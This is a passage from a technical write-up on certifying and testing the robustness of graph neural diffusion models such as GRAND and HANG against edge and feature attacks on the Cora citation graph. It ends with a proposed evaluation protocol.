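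pʳ (v₁ − v₂) > 1 − pʳ,

where v₁ and v₂ are the vote shares of the winning class and the runner-up on the clean graph. With p = 0.9, v₁ = 0.90 and v₂ = 0.05, this holds for up to five false edges. In practice one estimates the shares from a finite number of votes, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

The same argument covers injected nodes in a flow such as GRAND, where an unconnected node does not affect the others. In HANG, the energy is a norm over the whole graph, so even an unconnected node slightly changes how fast the other nodes' features change. For the argument to cover HANG, the procedure would also have to discard nodes that have lost all their edges before running the flow.

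The random step that provides this protection also deletes 90% of the genuine citations. To cover all 1,200 edges of the standard injection attack on Cora with this formula, p would have to exceed 0.9994, which would leave about three of the 5,429 citations. A sharper analysis would count only false edges close enough to affect the node, but certificates would probably still cover much smaller attacks than the experiments use.

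A similar certificate, based on random noise, covers attacks on the features. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5 in every entry and 97.7% of the votes agree, no change of length less than 1 can alter the prediction. Adding one word to a paper's zero-one vector is a change of length 1, so it falls just outside this guarantee. Noise of this size across 1,433 entries also has a typical length of 19, about four times the length of the vector for a paper with 20 words, so the network would have to learn to classify very noisy papers.

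Neither certificate uses anything specific to flows, so both also work for a GCN. They would allow a direct comparison of flows and GCNs by certified accuracy, the share of nodes whose prediction is both correct and provably safe. Song et al., Zhao et al. and Chu et al. report no certified accuracy for any of their models.

### A minimal test protocol

A convincing test of a graph flow would need at least the following steps:

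1. Fix the version of the graph, the split and the budget, and publish the altered graphs. Tune every model equally, using only clean validation nodes, and include a network that ignores edges.
2. Attack each trained model directly, using the exact gradient of the solver steps that make the prediction. Check that gradient against small measured changes in the loss.
3. Run the transferred attacks as well, and report the lowest score. For an attacker interested in one paper, count the paper as robust only if it survives every attack. HANG misclassifies 32% of Cora's test papers under white-box PGD and 35% under TDGIA, so between 32% and 65% could survive both.
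4. Raise the white-box budget from one edge per target until accuracy reaches that of the network without edges. If features can change freely too, continue until it reaches chance.
5. Repeat a sample of the attacks with a search that uses no gradients, and with at least two solvers in the model under attack.
6. Have someone who didn't build the model design an attack around its particular defence.
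7. Report certified accuracy for small budgets next to accuracy under attack. The true robustness of the smoothed model lies between the two.
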